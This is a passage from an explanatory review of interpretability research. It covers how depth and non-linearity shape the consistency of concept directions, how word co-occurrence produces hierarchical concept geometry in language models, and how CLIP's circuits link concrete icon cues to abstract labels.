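### How depth shifts control from inputs to targets

Both proofs predict perfect consistency once training is complete, but real networks usually fall short. Yang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres. The value of α didn't rise steadily, and it levelled off well below 1.

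Their theory starts with linear networks, which leave out φ. Such a network can compute only what a single layer could, but its layers still change during training in ways that depend on depth, and the equations have exact solutions. The theory scores the inputs and the training targets separately, treating each set of vectors as if it were a layer, to get α_x for the inputs and α_y for the targets. If the target has one number for shape and another for colour, "square minus circle" is the same for both colours, so α_y = 1. If each of the four combinations has its own label, the two differences are at right angles, so α_y = 0.

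After long training, the squared length of each part of the hidden code is proportional to (x yᴸ)^(1/(L+1)), where x and y are the squared lengths of that part in the inputs and targets and L is the number of hidden layers. Applying this to both p and q, and taking logarithms of their ratio, gives

arctanh α = [arctanh α_x + L · arctanh α_y] / (L + 1).

The function arctanh stretches the scale near 1. It turns 0.2 into 0.203 and 0.9 into 1.472, and grows without limit as α approaches 1. On this scale, the final score is a weighted average of the scores for the inputs and targets. With α_x = 0.2, α_y = 0.9 and one hidden layer, the average is (0.203 + 1.472)/2 = 0.837, which corresponds to α = 0.68. The last column of the table shows the result of swapping the two scores.

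| Hidden layers | Weight on inputs | Final α for α_x = 0.2, α_y = 0.9 | Final α for α_x = 0.9, α_y = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 0.87 | 0.32 |

Adding layers makes the form of the concept depend more on the targets and less on the inputs. Depth therefore makes a concept more consistent only if the targets are more consistent than the inputs. If either the inputs or the targets are perfectly consistent, the final score is 1 at any depth.

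The formula ties the form of the concept to the training data, but it doesn't imply that a deep network relies less on the input image. The network still needs evidence of corners or curves to place a shape on the square side of the direction.

The score also changes from layer to layer. At any point in training, the score at layer ℓ satisfies

arctanh α_ℓ = (1 − ℓ/L) arctanh α_x + (ℓ/L) arctanh α_L,

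provided that all the layers amplify each part of the code equally. In the four-layer example, the scores are 0.43, 0.61, 0.75 and 0.84. The concept becomes more consistent gradually, and no single layer does most of the work.

Yang and colleagues tested both predictions on small residual networks, which are convolutional networks whose blocks add to their input instead of replacing it. The pictures again showed red and blue cubes and spheres, with varying size, orientation and background colours. The researchers designed the targets to have an α_y of 0.6. Over 20 training runs at each depth, the final score rose as the number of blocks increased from two to eight. Within the eight-block networks, the score also rose from early blocks to late ones. These results support the predicted direction of the effects, but not the exact formula.

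The researchers found a similar pattern in published recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques. They compared V4, an intermediate area, with the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which comes later in visual processing. They tested two concepts, "natural" and "has limbs", using pictures of boats, tables, fruits and animals, and counted table legs as limbs. For both concepts, α was about 0.68 higher in IT. A probe for "natural" transferred between contexts with 65.5% accuracy in IT and 38.9% in V4, and a probe for "has limbs" with 59.9% in IT and 37.1% in V4. The V4 results are below the 50% expected from guessing, so the directions there tended to reverse between contexts. These results fit the prediction about depth, but the study covers only four categories, and nobody knows what the training targets of a visual cortex would be.

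The exact theory covers two concepts with two values each. It assumes that all four combinations are equally common, and that swapping squares and circles, or red and blue, leaves the pattern of similarities unchanged. These assumptions exclude pictures in which a concept is correlated with its context, such as owls that nearly always appear against a night sky. The formula therefore can't predict whether a network trained on such pictures would form a direction for owls or one for darkness.

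### Small initial weights and temporary consistency

The final score doesn't depend on the weights a network starts with, but the scores along the way do. In a linear network with one hidden layer, the squared length λ of each part of the code grows at the rate

dλ/dt = 2γλxy / (1 + γλ)²,

where γ is a constant that is larger when training penalises large output weights less. While λ is small, growth is exponential, and the part with the larger product xy quickly pulls ahead.

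Suppose that γ = 1, that xy is 1 for the shared part p and 0.2 for the colour-dependent part q, and that both start with λ = 0.000001. α starts at 0. By the time the shared part has grown 10,000-fold, the colour-dependent part has grown only 10,000^0.2 ≈ 6.3-fold, and α is 0.999. The shared part's growth then slows, the colour-dependent part begins to catch up, and α eventually falls to 0.38.

Smaller initial weights bring the peak in α closer to 1 and make it last longer. Each tenfold reduction in the starting value of λ prolongs the peak by roughly the same amount of time, so with small enough weights a training run of any fixed length would end before α fell noticeably. A researcher examining that network would find an almost perfect direction for shape, but only because the network hadn't yet learned how the shape difference depends on colour, which was present in both the inputs and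 the targets. With very large initial weights, α never rises noticeably above its final value.

The height of this early peak partly reflects another simplifying assumption, that the output weights are always the best possible ones for the current hidden layer. When Yang and colleagues simulated training with all the weights learning at the same rate, α differed from the simplified version early on but was close to it later. The residual networks are better evidence because they were trained in the ordinary way. Their highest α during training fell as the researchers increased the variance of the initial weights from 0.03 to 30.

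### What the non-linearity changes

Inputs have more influence on how a network arranges its hidden vectors when it uses ReLU than when it uses tanh, a symmetrical S-shaped function. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) showed this in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, in experiments with four clusters of random points, two for each label. The tanh networks arranged their hidden vectors mainly by label, while the ReLU networks kept more of the differences between clusters with the same label.

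The cause is how individual neurons learn. A ReLU neuron learns only from inputs that activate it, so one that initially responds more to a particular cluster becomes more specialised in it. A tanh neuron learns least from inputs that already produce a strong positive or negative response. If it responds strongly to one cluster, it therefore learns more from the other cluster with the same label, and its responses to the two become more equal.

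Yang and colleagues explain the same difference mathematically for very wide networks with one hidden layer. With an S-shaped function similar to tanh, the final α is close to the linear prediction. With ReLU, perfectly consistent targets are not enough to bring α to 1. When the data are centred on zero and shape and colour are equally strong, α_x must also be at least 0. If α_x is −0.73, so that the shape difference nearly reverses between colours, the final α is about −0.33, whereas a linear network would reach 1.

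These scores describe the values that enter φ. Passing them through φ lowers the score further, a result that Yang and colleagues call the attenuation law:

α_after = A · α_before, with A between 0 and 1.

A neuron that is active for only one of the four kinds of picture, red squares, contributes to u_red but not to u_blue, which makes the two differences less alike. For example, if the four means form a square centred on zero, α is 1 before a ReLU and about 0.47 after it.

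The attenuation law gives a different result from the proof by Wang and colleagues, in which α is 1 after a ReLU, because the two theories make different assumptions about the neurons. The attenuation law assumes that the values entering a very wide layer are normally distributed across its neurons, so about half are negative and the ReLU sets them to zero. In the solutions that Wang and colleagues describe, the neurons fall into a few groups and none of the values is negative, so the ReLU changes nothing. The attenuation in a trained network should therefore depend on how specialised its neurons have become.

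If the law holds in large models, removing a non-linearity should raise α. Yang and colleagues first tested this on DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels, using the same red and blue shapes. They modified one layer at a time, replacing the MLP's GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, with a function that leaves its input unchanged. The score for shape rose or stayed the same in all 24 layers. In the unmodified model, α also increased with depth.

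For language, they used Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, and 18 concepts, each a translation from one language to another. Each concept had 80 word pairs, such as "water" and "agua" for English to Spanish. They subtracted one word's vector from the other's in every pair, then averaged the cosine between two differences over all 3,160 combinations. Making the non-linear part of the last MLP linear raised this average for all 18 concepts, from a mean of 0.207 to 0.242.

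The researchers then trained a probe on 40 of the word pairs to tell the two languages apart and tested it on the other 40. Removing the non-linearity raised its mean accuracy from 94.4% to 95.3%. Accuracy improved or stayed the same for 17 concepts, and fell from 85.0% to 83.8% for French and Spanish. The concept therefore becomes slightly easier to read, but this doesn't show that the model itself works better without the non-linearity. The proof of the attenuation law covers ReLU and one S-shaped function but not GELU.

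Even before the change, the probe was right 94% of the time, although α was only about 0.2. This is possible because a probe combines many examples. Much of the difference between "water" and "agua" is specific to those two words, and averaging over pairs cancels part of it. If all the differences had the same length and a cosine of 0.207 with one another, the average of 40 would have a cosine of about 0.43 with a new one. A probe can therefore be highly accurate even when the differences vary considerably from word to word.

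## How word statistics arrange general and specific concepts

The score α shows whether a single concept keeps the same direction across contexts, but not how the directions of related concepts are arranged. Two theories predict nearly the same geometry for families of concepts such as owl, bird and animal, in which each concept is a kind of the next. One theory starts from what a language model should be able to do with a concept, and the other starts from how often words appear near each other in text.

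### A parent concept plus a refinement

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the output vectors g(y) that a language model compares with its context vector to predict the next token. They required that adding a vector for "animal" to the context vector should make animal words more likely without making birds more likely relative to mammals. Otherwise, the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and "bird".

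Adding a vector v to the context vector changes the log odds of token y₁ against token y₀ by

v · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)).

For the "animal" vector v, this change must be zero whenever both tokens are animal words. All animal words must therefore have the same dot product with v, so "cat" counts as an animal as much as "dog" does. All other words must also share a single dot product with v, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. Park and colleagues then choose the length of v so that the dot product for animal words is ‖v‖².

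The difference v_bird − v_animal represents the contrast between birds and other animals. Since the "animal" vector must not affect that contrast,

v_animal · (v_bird − v_animal) = 0.

For example, "animal" could be (2, 0, 0), "bird" (2, 1, 0) and "mammal" (2, 0, 1). Adding (0, 1, 0) turns "animal" into "bird", and this refinement is at right angles to "animal". "Bird" and "mammal" have a cosine of 0.8 because they share the "animal" part. This overlap could make it hard for a sparse autoencoder to separate parent and child concepts.

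These angles depend on the choice of coordinates. If all the output vectors are stretched in one direction and the context vectors are shrunk to match, the angles change but every probability stays the same. Park and colleagues chose coordinates by whitening, which centres the output vectors and rescales them so that they vary equally in all directions. The right angles disappeared without whitening.

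The researchers tested the theory on Google's Gemma 2B, using 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet. They estimated a vector for each category from 70% of its words and tested it on the rest. A word's score was the dot product of its output vector and the category vector, divided by the category vector's squared length. For most categories, held-out members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0, as predicted. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the words, held-out members also scored about 0. Llama 3 8B gave similar results.

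They also calculated how adding the vector for a broad contrast would affect that contrast and a narrower one below it.

| Broad contrast added | Change in its log odds | Narrower contrast | Change in its log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 | Crystal to food | 0.38 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 | Athlete to player | −0.15 |

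The narrower contrasts barely changed on average, but individual word pairs did change. The standard deviation for mammals and reptiles was 1.22, and a change of that size multiplies the odds by more than three. These figures are dot products between vectors, which are the same for any context, so they don't show how the model's writing would change. The researchers also used the same words to estimate the vectors and to measure the changes.

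### Right angles without meaning

The main test of the theory is whether the cosine between v_parent and v_child − v_parent is zero. It was close to zero across the WordNet categories, and far from zero when Park and colleagues replaced the true parent with a random category. This control is weaker than it looks, because a random parent would fail the test even if the vectors contained no information about meaning. If the child and the false parent are unrelated vectors of equal length, at right angles, the cosine is −0.71.

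In another, more troubling control, the researchers shuffled the output vectors but used all the words in each category, and the right angles remained. This happens because every word in the child category also belongs to the parent. Suppose a parent category has N words whose vectors have length 1 and are all at right angles to each other, and each category's vector is the average of its words' vectors. Then v_child · v_parent and ‖v_parent‖² both equal 1/N, so the child's refinement, v_child − v_parent, is exactly at right angles to v_parent, whatever the words mean.

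The online critique *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* found similar patterns with five nonsense categories, each made up of about 100 random objects, and with random output vectors instead of a trained model's. In another test, words for joy appeared unrelated to sadness, although one would expect them to be opposites. The critique attributes these results to whitening and the number of dimensions. In the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma 2B, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 0.02.

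These objections don't explain one of Park and colleagues' results. They drew a separate random 70% of the words for each category, so the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's. With shuffled vectors, the cosine moved to about −0.2, but with the real ones it stayed close to zero. It stayed there because words in the same category have similar vectors, so different samples from a category have similar averages. Anything that gives related words similar vectors might therefore produce cosines near zero.

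### Measuring how often words appear together

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, propose that ordinary word statistics are enough. Let P_ij be the probability of finding words i and j together within a window of text, and P_i and P_j their separate probabilities. The standard measure of association is pointwise mutual information:

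PMI_ij = log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)).

It is zero if two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. Nava and Wyart use a bounded version, the normalised co-occurrence matrix:

M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j)) = 2 tanh(PMI_ij / 2).

When two words appear together 1.1 times as often as chance predicts, PMI and M* are both about 0.095. When they appear together three times as often as chance predicts, PMI is 1.10 and M* is 1. M* can't exceed 2, however strong the association is.

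This matrix helps explain word2vec, an older method that learns one fixed vector for each word from the words around it. Under a close approximation to its training objective, word2vec fits the vectors so that their dot products match M*. These vectors are built from the eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector is a pattern of values across the words that multiplication by M* only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Each eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue is multiplied by the square root of that eigenvalue to give one coordinate of the word vectors. The patterns with the largest eigenvalues, called the leading components, therefore account for most of the differences and similarities between word vectors.

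The theory assumes that M* depends only on the number of steps between two words in the WordNet tree, so that M*_ij = f(d), where f is positive and falls as the distance d grows. Nava and Wyart checked this on English Wikipedia, counting words up to 16 positions apart and giving closer pairs more weight. The average of M* fell roughly exponentially, and they fitted

f(d) = 1.967 · e^(−1.235d).

Each extra step reduces the average by about 71%. Individual pairs scatter around this curve, and the theory ignores that scatter.

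### A tree of seven words

The smallest useful example has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" under "animal". The last column of the table converts each value of f back into a ratio.

| Steps | Example | f(d) | Co-occurrence relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird, bird | 1.967 | about 120 times |
| 1 | bird, animal | 0.572 | 1.80 times |
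| 2 | bird, fish | 0.166 | 1.18 times |
| 3 | bird, plant | 0.048 | 1.05 times |
| 4 | bird, flower | 0.014 | 1.01 times |

The pattern that separates birds from fish assigns 1 to "bird", −1 to "fish" and 0 to every other word. Multiplying it by M* changes the value for "bird" to f(0) − f(2) = 1.80 and the value for "fish" to −1.80. Every other word is equally far from "bird" and "fish", so their contributions cancel and its value stays at 0. The pattern is therefore an eigenvector of M* with eigenvalue 1.80. The same calculation applies to "flower" and "tree".

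The split between plants and animals involves six words. Give "animal" the value a, and "bird" and "fish" the value b. Give "plant" −a, and "flower" and "tree" −b. "Organism" gets zero. Multiplication by M* produces these new values:

animal: [f(0) − f(2)]a + 2[f(1) − f(3)]b = 1.801a + 1.047b

bird: [f(1) − f(3)]a + [f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4)]b = 0.524a + 2.105b.

For an eigenvector, these must equal λa and λb, where λ is the eigenvalue. This requires

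(1.801 − λ)(2.105 − λ) = 1.047 × 0.524,

which simplifies to λ² − 3.906λ + 3.242 = 0. The solutions are 2.71 and 1.20. For the larger one, a and b have the same sign, so all the animal words lie on one side and all the plant words on the other.

The broad split has the larger eigenvalue, 2.71 against 1.80, because more words support it. "Fish" is on the same side as "bird" in the broad split but on the opposite side in the narrow one. Nava and Wyart proved that broader splits have larger eigenvalues in balanced trees of any depth. The calculation for a broader split contains the calculation for a narrower one, and adding rows and columns to a symmetric matrix can't lower its largest eigenvalue.

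The strongest component, with an eigenvalue of 3.47, has the same sign for all seven words, so it doesn't divide the tree. The plant–animal split is the next strongest, although the eigenvalues of the two narrower splits add up to more, at 3.60.

An earlier theory predicts a similar order for networks trained on labelled examples. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli analysed linear networks that learn to predict an item's properties, such as whether a canary can fly. Each pattern linking items to properties has a strength, measured by its singular value s, and a network with one hidden layer learns the pattern in a time roughly proportional to 1/s.

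Suppose that a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose can all grow, that only the animals move, that only the plants have roots, and that each item has one property of its own. The split between animals and plants has a relative strength of 1.73, compared with 1 for the split between the canary and the salmon. The network therefore learns the broad split in about 58% of the time it needs for the finer one, ignoring a logarithmic factor. In between, it can make systematic errors. Saxe and colleagues showed that a network can become more confident that salmon can fly, because it has learned that salmon are animals but not yet how they differ from canaries. Unlike the co-occurrence theory, which needs only text, their theory needs a list of properties for each item.

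### Tests on word vectors and Gemma

To test the predictions on a larger scale, Nava and Wyart sampled balanced trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each of 21 top-level words. For each tree, they compared the k leading eigenvectors predicted by the fitted formula, V_k, with those calculated from real word vectors, U_k:

g(k) = ‖U_kᵀV_k‖² / k.

The numerator is the sum of the squared dot products between every eigenvector in one set and every eigenvector in the other. The score is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace, and k/15 on average for random directions. If two pairs of eigenvectors share one direction and are otherwise at right angles, the score is 0.5. The score must compare whole subspaces because the bird–fish and flower–tree splits have the same eigenvalue, so any mixture of the two is also an eigenvector.

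Both the word2vec-style vectors and Gemma 2B's output vectors matched the predictions much better than shuffled vectors did. One control shuffled vectors across the whole vocabulary, and a stricter one shuffled only the 15 vectors within each tree. Similar results with a different formula for f suggest that the exact exponential shape isn't essential. With seven-word trees, which allowed 144 top-level words, the match was still better than the stricter control for most of those words.

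The Gemma result is more informative than the word2vec result because Gemma learned its vectors by predicting text. Nava and Wyart built the word2vec vectors directly from the eigenvectors of M* instead of training the model. That test shows that the distance formula describes real co-occurrence data reasonably well, but not whether training would find the same structure. Both tests cover only balanced trees and exclude ambiguous words such as "bank".

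The researchers then created artificial vectors from the fitted formula and WordNet distances alone, and applied the angle test to them, again drawing a separate 70% of the words for each category. The refinements were nearly perpendicular to the true parents but not to random ones. Even without noise, they weren't exactly perpendicular to the true parents.

### Where the geometry comes from and whether the model uses it

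Vectors that reflect only average co-occurrence also form these right angles, so finding them in Gemma doesn't favour a special mechanism for hierarchy. The co-occurrence theory also predicts which components should be strongest, while the steering requirement does not. However, Park and colleagues set out to explain only what structure linear representations of concepts would have if they existed, not why concepts have them.

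The artificial vectors only partly answer the causal question. Nava and Wyart built them from WordNet distances, so the angle test shows what follows when similarity decreases with distance in a tree. Co-occurrence in Wikipedia has that pattern, which makes it a plausible cause, but other properties of language might have it too. Neither study ran the more direct test of training models on text in which co-occurrence conflicts with the taxonomy, for example text that mentions owls more often with flowers than with other birds.

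Even if co-occurrence fully explains the geometry, the model may still use that geometry. Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation may be useful for function "but is not driven by it". Their evidence does not establish that function plays no part, since training the model to predict text well might favour the same arrangement. If an earlier layer moves Gemma's context vector along the "animal" direction, animal words become more likely, regardless of how that direction arose. Testing whether earlier layers do this requires intervening on the model as it runs.

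The output vectors also can't show whether a concept is tied to the input, because each token has the same output vector in every sentence. They are evidence that it is tied to the training data. Testing whether "animal" becomes active because a sentence mentions an owl requires looking at hidden layers, where the evidence for this geometry is weaker. When Nava and Wyart gave single words to Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, vectors from the middle layer matched the predicted components better than shuffled vectors did, but much less closely than the output vectors did.

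### Hierarchy in hidden layers

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for parent concepts in the hidden layers of four models from the Llama and Qwen families. For a prompt such as "Tokyo is part of", they approximated the model's own computation from the vector for "Tokyo" in an earlier layer to the vector for "Japan" in a later one:

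o ≈ Ws + b,

where s is the child's vector and o is the parent's. W averages the model's sensitivity to small changes in s over many examples. Running this map approximately backwards gives each parent a direction in the space of child vectors, such as a "part of Japan" direction. The predicted parent is the one whose direction has the largest dot product with the child's vector.

The researchers fitted the maps on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others. For places, they fitted on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested on Asia and Africa. They kept only relations for which the model's output was already correct. To test whether the directions affect the output, they subtracted the old parent's direction from the child's vector at every layer and added the new parent's. They counted the intervention as a success if the new parent became more likely than the old one.

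In Llama 3.1 8B, the method identified the correct parent in 75% of cases and changed the preferred parent in 56%, compared with 55% and 35% for a standard linear classifier. Random directions of the same size changed the preferred parent in 0.14% of cases. Across the four models, accuracy fell from 74–84% to below 2% when the researchers shuffled the parent labels at test time. The directions therefore distinguish between individual parents, not only between general and specific words. The 56% counts every case in which the model preferred the new parent to the old one. The new parent became the top answer among all the candidates in only 31% of cases.

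Being able to read a parent from the hidden layers didn't guarantee being able to change the model's answer. On a set of relations that all four models knew, the correct parent of an organism could be read from Qwen3 14B's vectors 80% of the time, but the intervention succeeded in only 12% of cases. Directions learned in one domain, such as places, often helped identify parents in another but rarely changed the model's answers there. Sakata and colleagues conclude that different domains use different subspaces with a similar internal arrangement. The study didn't test whether the hidden layers have the right angles found in the output vectors.

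Changing only the direct parent sometimes changed higher ancestors too. After the researchers changed the parent of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco inside Llama 3.1 8B, the model ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia, and Africa above Asia. For places where all three levels should have changed, the model ranked the new country above the old one in 30% of cases, the new region above the old one in 56%, and the new continent above the old one in 63%. Higher ancestors that should have stayed the same did so in 85% of cases.

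The continent thus changed more often than the country, which is hard to explain if the model first identifies the country and then infers the continent from it. The direction for Morocco may already contain a component for Africa, much as the vector for "bird" contains the vector for "animal". The intervention would then directly lead the model to place Tiberias in Africa, even when it failed to make Morocco the preferred country.

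## How vision models recognise abstract concepts from concrete cues

General concepts such as "animal" cover things that a camera can photograph, but "angry" is abstract in the everyday sense because it has no shape or colour of its own. An image network receives only pixels, so it can recognise anger only from visible cues such as a frown, a red face or, in an icon, a flame.

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, proposed that vision transformers reach abstract concepts through metonymy, in which one thing stands for another from the same situation, as "Hollywood" can stand for the film industry. Ghosh, Liu and Jiang (2026), in *A Computational Approach to Visual Metonymy*, describe how this works in images. A canvas and a paintbrush can suggest an artist who isn't in the picture, and a courtroom, a gown and a gavel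 can suggest a judge. Metaphor connects two different domains. By that definition, a frown is a metonymic cue for anger, because angry people frown. A flame seems closer to a metaphor for anger, although Ding and colleagues use it as their main example.

They hypothesise that the network first detects concrete concepts, called anchors, whose features then drive the abstract prediction. This would help explain how a model can learn "angry" from few direct examples. The captions used to train the CLIP model they studied contain mostly concrete words, so the model had comparatively few examples of abstract concepts to learn from.

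### A collection of icons

The researchers used a database of people's ratings of English words for concreteness and for imageability, which is how easily a word brings a picture to mind. They rescaled both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and kept words with concreteness below 0.6 and imageability above 0.4, which left 1,355 concepts. "Chemistry" passed because test tubes are a standard picture of it, while "dog" was too concrete and "truth" was too hard to picture. The limit on concreteness is fairly loose because a stricter one left many concepts without enough usable icons. The study covers abstract concepts that already have a standard picture and leaves out those that are hardest to picture.

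For these concepts they collected 269,610 icons, about 200 per concept, from Flaticon, an online icon library. Icons have almost no background, so a network can't rely on accidental surroundings like the night sky behind an owl. But designers want people to understand an icon at a glance, so nearly everything in it is a deliberate cue. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that accepts images, sorted the icons by whether they included the written label.

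| Subset | Contents | Icons |
|---|---|---|
| Visual icon | Pictures, without the written label | 261,949 |
| Mix | Pictures and the written label, such as "NEWS" with a microphone and a globe | 3,926 |
| Visual text | Mainly the written label | 3,735 |

Text-recognition software found letters or digits in 1.0% of the visual icons and in 99.8% of the icons in each of the other subsets, so the sorting seems reliable.

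The main experiments used 100 concepts from each subset and ten icons per concept, for a total of 3,000 icons. CLIP classifies an icon by comparing the icon's vector with a text vector for each candidate label and picking the label with the highest cosine similarity. It chose the correct label for 74.3% of the icons. Two thirds of the 3,000 icons spell out the label, so CLIP is probably less accurate on pictures alone.

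### Tracing a label back through the network

Ding and colleagues trained a transcoder for each of CLIP's 12 layers, and did the same for DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. Each transcoder had 49,152 features, with at most 1,024 active on any one image patch. Although trained on ImageNet photographs, the transcoders approximated the MLPs fairly well on icons. Replacing all 12 of CLIP's MLPs with transcoders reduced accuracy on the icons only from 74.3% to 72.9%, although the most likely label changed for about one icon in ten.

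They then calculated how much each feature contributed to later ones, as in attribution graphs for language models. They averaged the activations over all the patches, which again leaves out where each part of the picture is.

Starting from the score for the correct label, they traced every positive contribution backwards. A measure they call MassFlow (MF) records how much of the credit for the label passes through each feature. The label itself has a MassFlow of 1. Each node then divides its own MassFlow among the features that contribute to it, in proportion to the size of their contributions:

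MF(s) = Σ_t [A(s→t) / Σ_s′ A(s′→t)] · MF(t),

where A(s→t) is the contribution of feature s to node t, and the sums include only positive contributions.

In a small graph with invented numbers, the label "angry" receives a contribution of 3 from a feature for fire, 1 from a feature for frowning faces and −2 from a feature for yellow. The method discards the negative contribution. The fire feature receives 2 from a feature for red and 1 from a feature for curved outlines. The frowning-face feature receives 1 from the red feature and 1 from a feature for circles.

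| Feature | Calculation | MassFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | 3/4 × 1 | 0.75 |
| Frowning face | 1/4 × 1 | 0.25 |
| Red | 2/3 × 0.75 + 1/2 × 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Curved outline | 1/3 × 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Circle | 1/2 × 0.25 | 0.125 |

These values add up to 2, not 1, because the method counts the same credit again at every step back. MassFlow is in effect the probability that a random walk backwards from the label passes through a feature, if the walk chooses stronger connections more often. "Red" scores almost as high as "fire" here, even though it affects the label only through the fire and the face. A high score for an early feature such as "red" therefore doesn't mean that the network uses it as direct evidence of anger.

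Leaving out negative contributions also hides part of the computation. In InceptionV1's car detector, negative weights ruled out upside-down cars. A graph of positive contributions can't show what counts as evidence against anger.

### How the features get their names

The features in the graph need names before "fire" can be linked to "angry". GPT-5-nano listed ten things visible in each icon, and the researchers pooled these words for each abstract concept. GPT-5-nano then marked which words in the pooled list applied to each icon. It also assigned each word a type: perceptual (such as "red" or "circle"), object ("face"), textual (visible letters) or abstract (such as sadness inferred from a frown). People who checked the lists marked an average of 0.68 words out of ten as missing from the icon, compared with 8.36 when the lists came from random icons.

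To name feature i in icon k, the researchers gave each word j the score

Score(i, j | k) = r(i, j) · G(j, k).

Here r(i, j) is the standardised rank correlation between the feature's activation and the presence of the word across many icons, and G(j, k) is 1 if the word applies to this icon and 0 otherwise. If a feature correlates with both "red" and "circle" but the icon contains no circle, only "red" remains.

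This rule keeps the names plausible, but it also removes a possible test of whether features are tied to the input. If a feature for fire activated on an icon with no fire in it, the procedure would replace the name "fire" with the name of something the icon did contain, so every named feature is guaranteed to match the icon. The correlations also can't separate cues that designers usually draw together. If nearly all the flames in the icons for "angry" are red, a feature that responds only to red will also correlate with "fire".

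### Colours, objects and written words

Circuits contained an average of 162 of the almost 590,000 features in the 12 transcoders. MassFlow was highest in layers 0–1 and 4–5, and dropped sharply after layer 6. Perceptual features had the largest share at every depth, but the shares of object, textual and abstract features gradually grew in later layers. The catalogue of features in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* shows a shift in the same direction. However, no layer marked a switch from colours and shapes to objects, or from objects to ideas. To check the feature types, three people judged the name of each of 375 features. Where a majority agreed on a type, it matched GPT-5-nano's in 84.6% of cases.

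The researchers also grouped paths from the input to the label by the types of feature along them. Perceptual features dominated many paths throughout, and objects dominated others. Paths for icons that were mainly writing formed a distinct group, in which perceptual features led to textual ones. One path to "bang" ran through "black" and "stroke", then "cartoon" and "bright", then "font". For these icons, CLIP seems to read the label rather than infer it from a picture, an ability that also makes it vulnerable to misleading text. The 20 groups per subset are a convenient description, since no standard clustering measure clearly favoured any particular number.

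If a network progressed steadily from concrete details to an abstract concept, the names along a path should become increasingly similar to the label. Ding and colleagues tested this with word vectors from BERT, scoring each similarity relative to what is typical for that label. Similarity rose along some paths, but on others it stayed flat, peaked early, or fell and then recovered. This counts against a steady progression, but not necessarily against metonymy, because a good cue, such as a gavel for a judge, doesn't have to resemble its target in meaning.

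DINOv2 is a useful comparison because it never learned from words and has no vector for "angry". The researchers instead used the average vector of each concept's icons as the target, and in a second version a vector built from transcoder features. The spread of MassFlow over layers and types was broadly similar to CLIP's, but the route through written words was much weaker, as one would expect from a model trained without captions. The similarity is harder to interpret. The average-vector target for "angry" represents only what the icons for "angry" look like, so a similar pattern across layers may reflect how vision transformers process icons in general, with no special connection to abstract concepts. Icons for concrete concepts such as "dog" would have helped to settle this, but the selection rule excluded them.

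### Whether the anchors are metonymic

A feature for "circle" may be on the path to the label "angry" only because faces are round. To find out how many anchors have a more specific connection with their labels, Ding and colleagues took 300 links between a high-MassFlow anchor and its label, plus 75 controls that paired an anchor with the wrong label. Three people judged each link, using plain descriptions of the possible relations that left out the word "metonymy". The figures below cover the real links on which a majority agreed.

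| How the anchor relates to the label | Share |
|---|---|
| A specific cue from the same thing, event or situation (metonymic) | 45.6% |
| Names the label directly, or a type of it | 21.3% |
| Represents the label by convention or comparison | 7.7% |
| Any of these specific relations | 74.6% |

Only 22.9% of the controls had any specific relation, so the difference is large. But the 74.6% includes direct names, which don't link one concept to another. Without them, 53.3% of the links were indirect as the hypothesis requires, and fewer than half were metonymic.

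The control is also easy to beat. Designers choose the elements of an "angry" icon to suggest anger, so almost any of them would probably fit "angry" better than a random label. A harder control would use low-MassFlow features from the same icon, to test whether high-MassFlow features fit the concept better than the rest of the drawing.

### Disrupting the circuits

The next experiment tested whether CLIP depends on the features in these circuits. The researchers ranked the paths in each circuit by total contribution and selected paths in that order until their features carried a chosen share of the MassFlow. They then added random noise to those features' outputs and measured the change in the loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label. At the third of four noise levels, disrupting features that carried 50% of the MassFlow raised the loss by more than 2. An increase of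 2 corresponds to roughly a sevenfold drop in p, for example from 0.74 to 0.10.

Adding the same noise to an equal number of randomly chosen features outside the circuit had almost no effect. At the highest noise level, the loss rose by 1.45 to 3.40 for the circuits, depending on how much of the MassFlow was disrupted, and by at most 0.0058 for the random features. But about 95% of transcoder features are inactive for any given icon, so most of the random ones probably had no part in processing it. Equally active features from outside the circuit would have been a fairer comparison.

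A second experiment kept the circuit and disrupted all the other features. The circuit on its own did no better than a random set of features of the same size. Restoring the most active 3% of the other features brought the label's score back to 50% of normal, and restoring 4% brought it to 98%. With a random set in place of the circuit, the score stayed low no matter how many of the other features were restored.

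Ding and colleagues conclude that the circuit is a necessary backbone that needs only a small complement, but the complement may not be small. The 4% appears to refer to all the features outside the circuit. If so, it comes to about 23,600 features, compared with 162 in an average circuit. Only about 29,500 features are active for a typical icon, so restoring 4% would bring back most of them.

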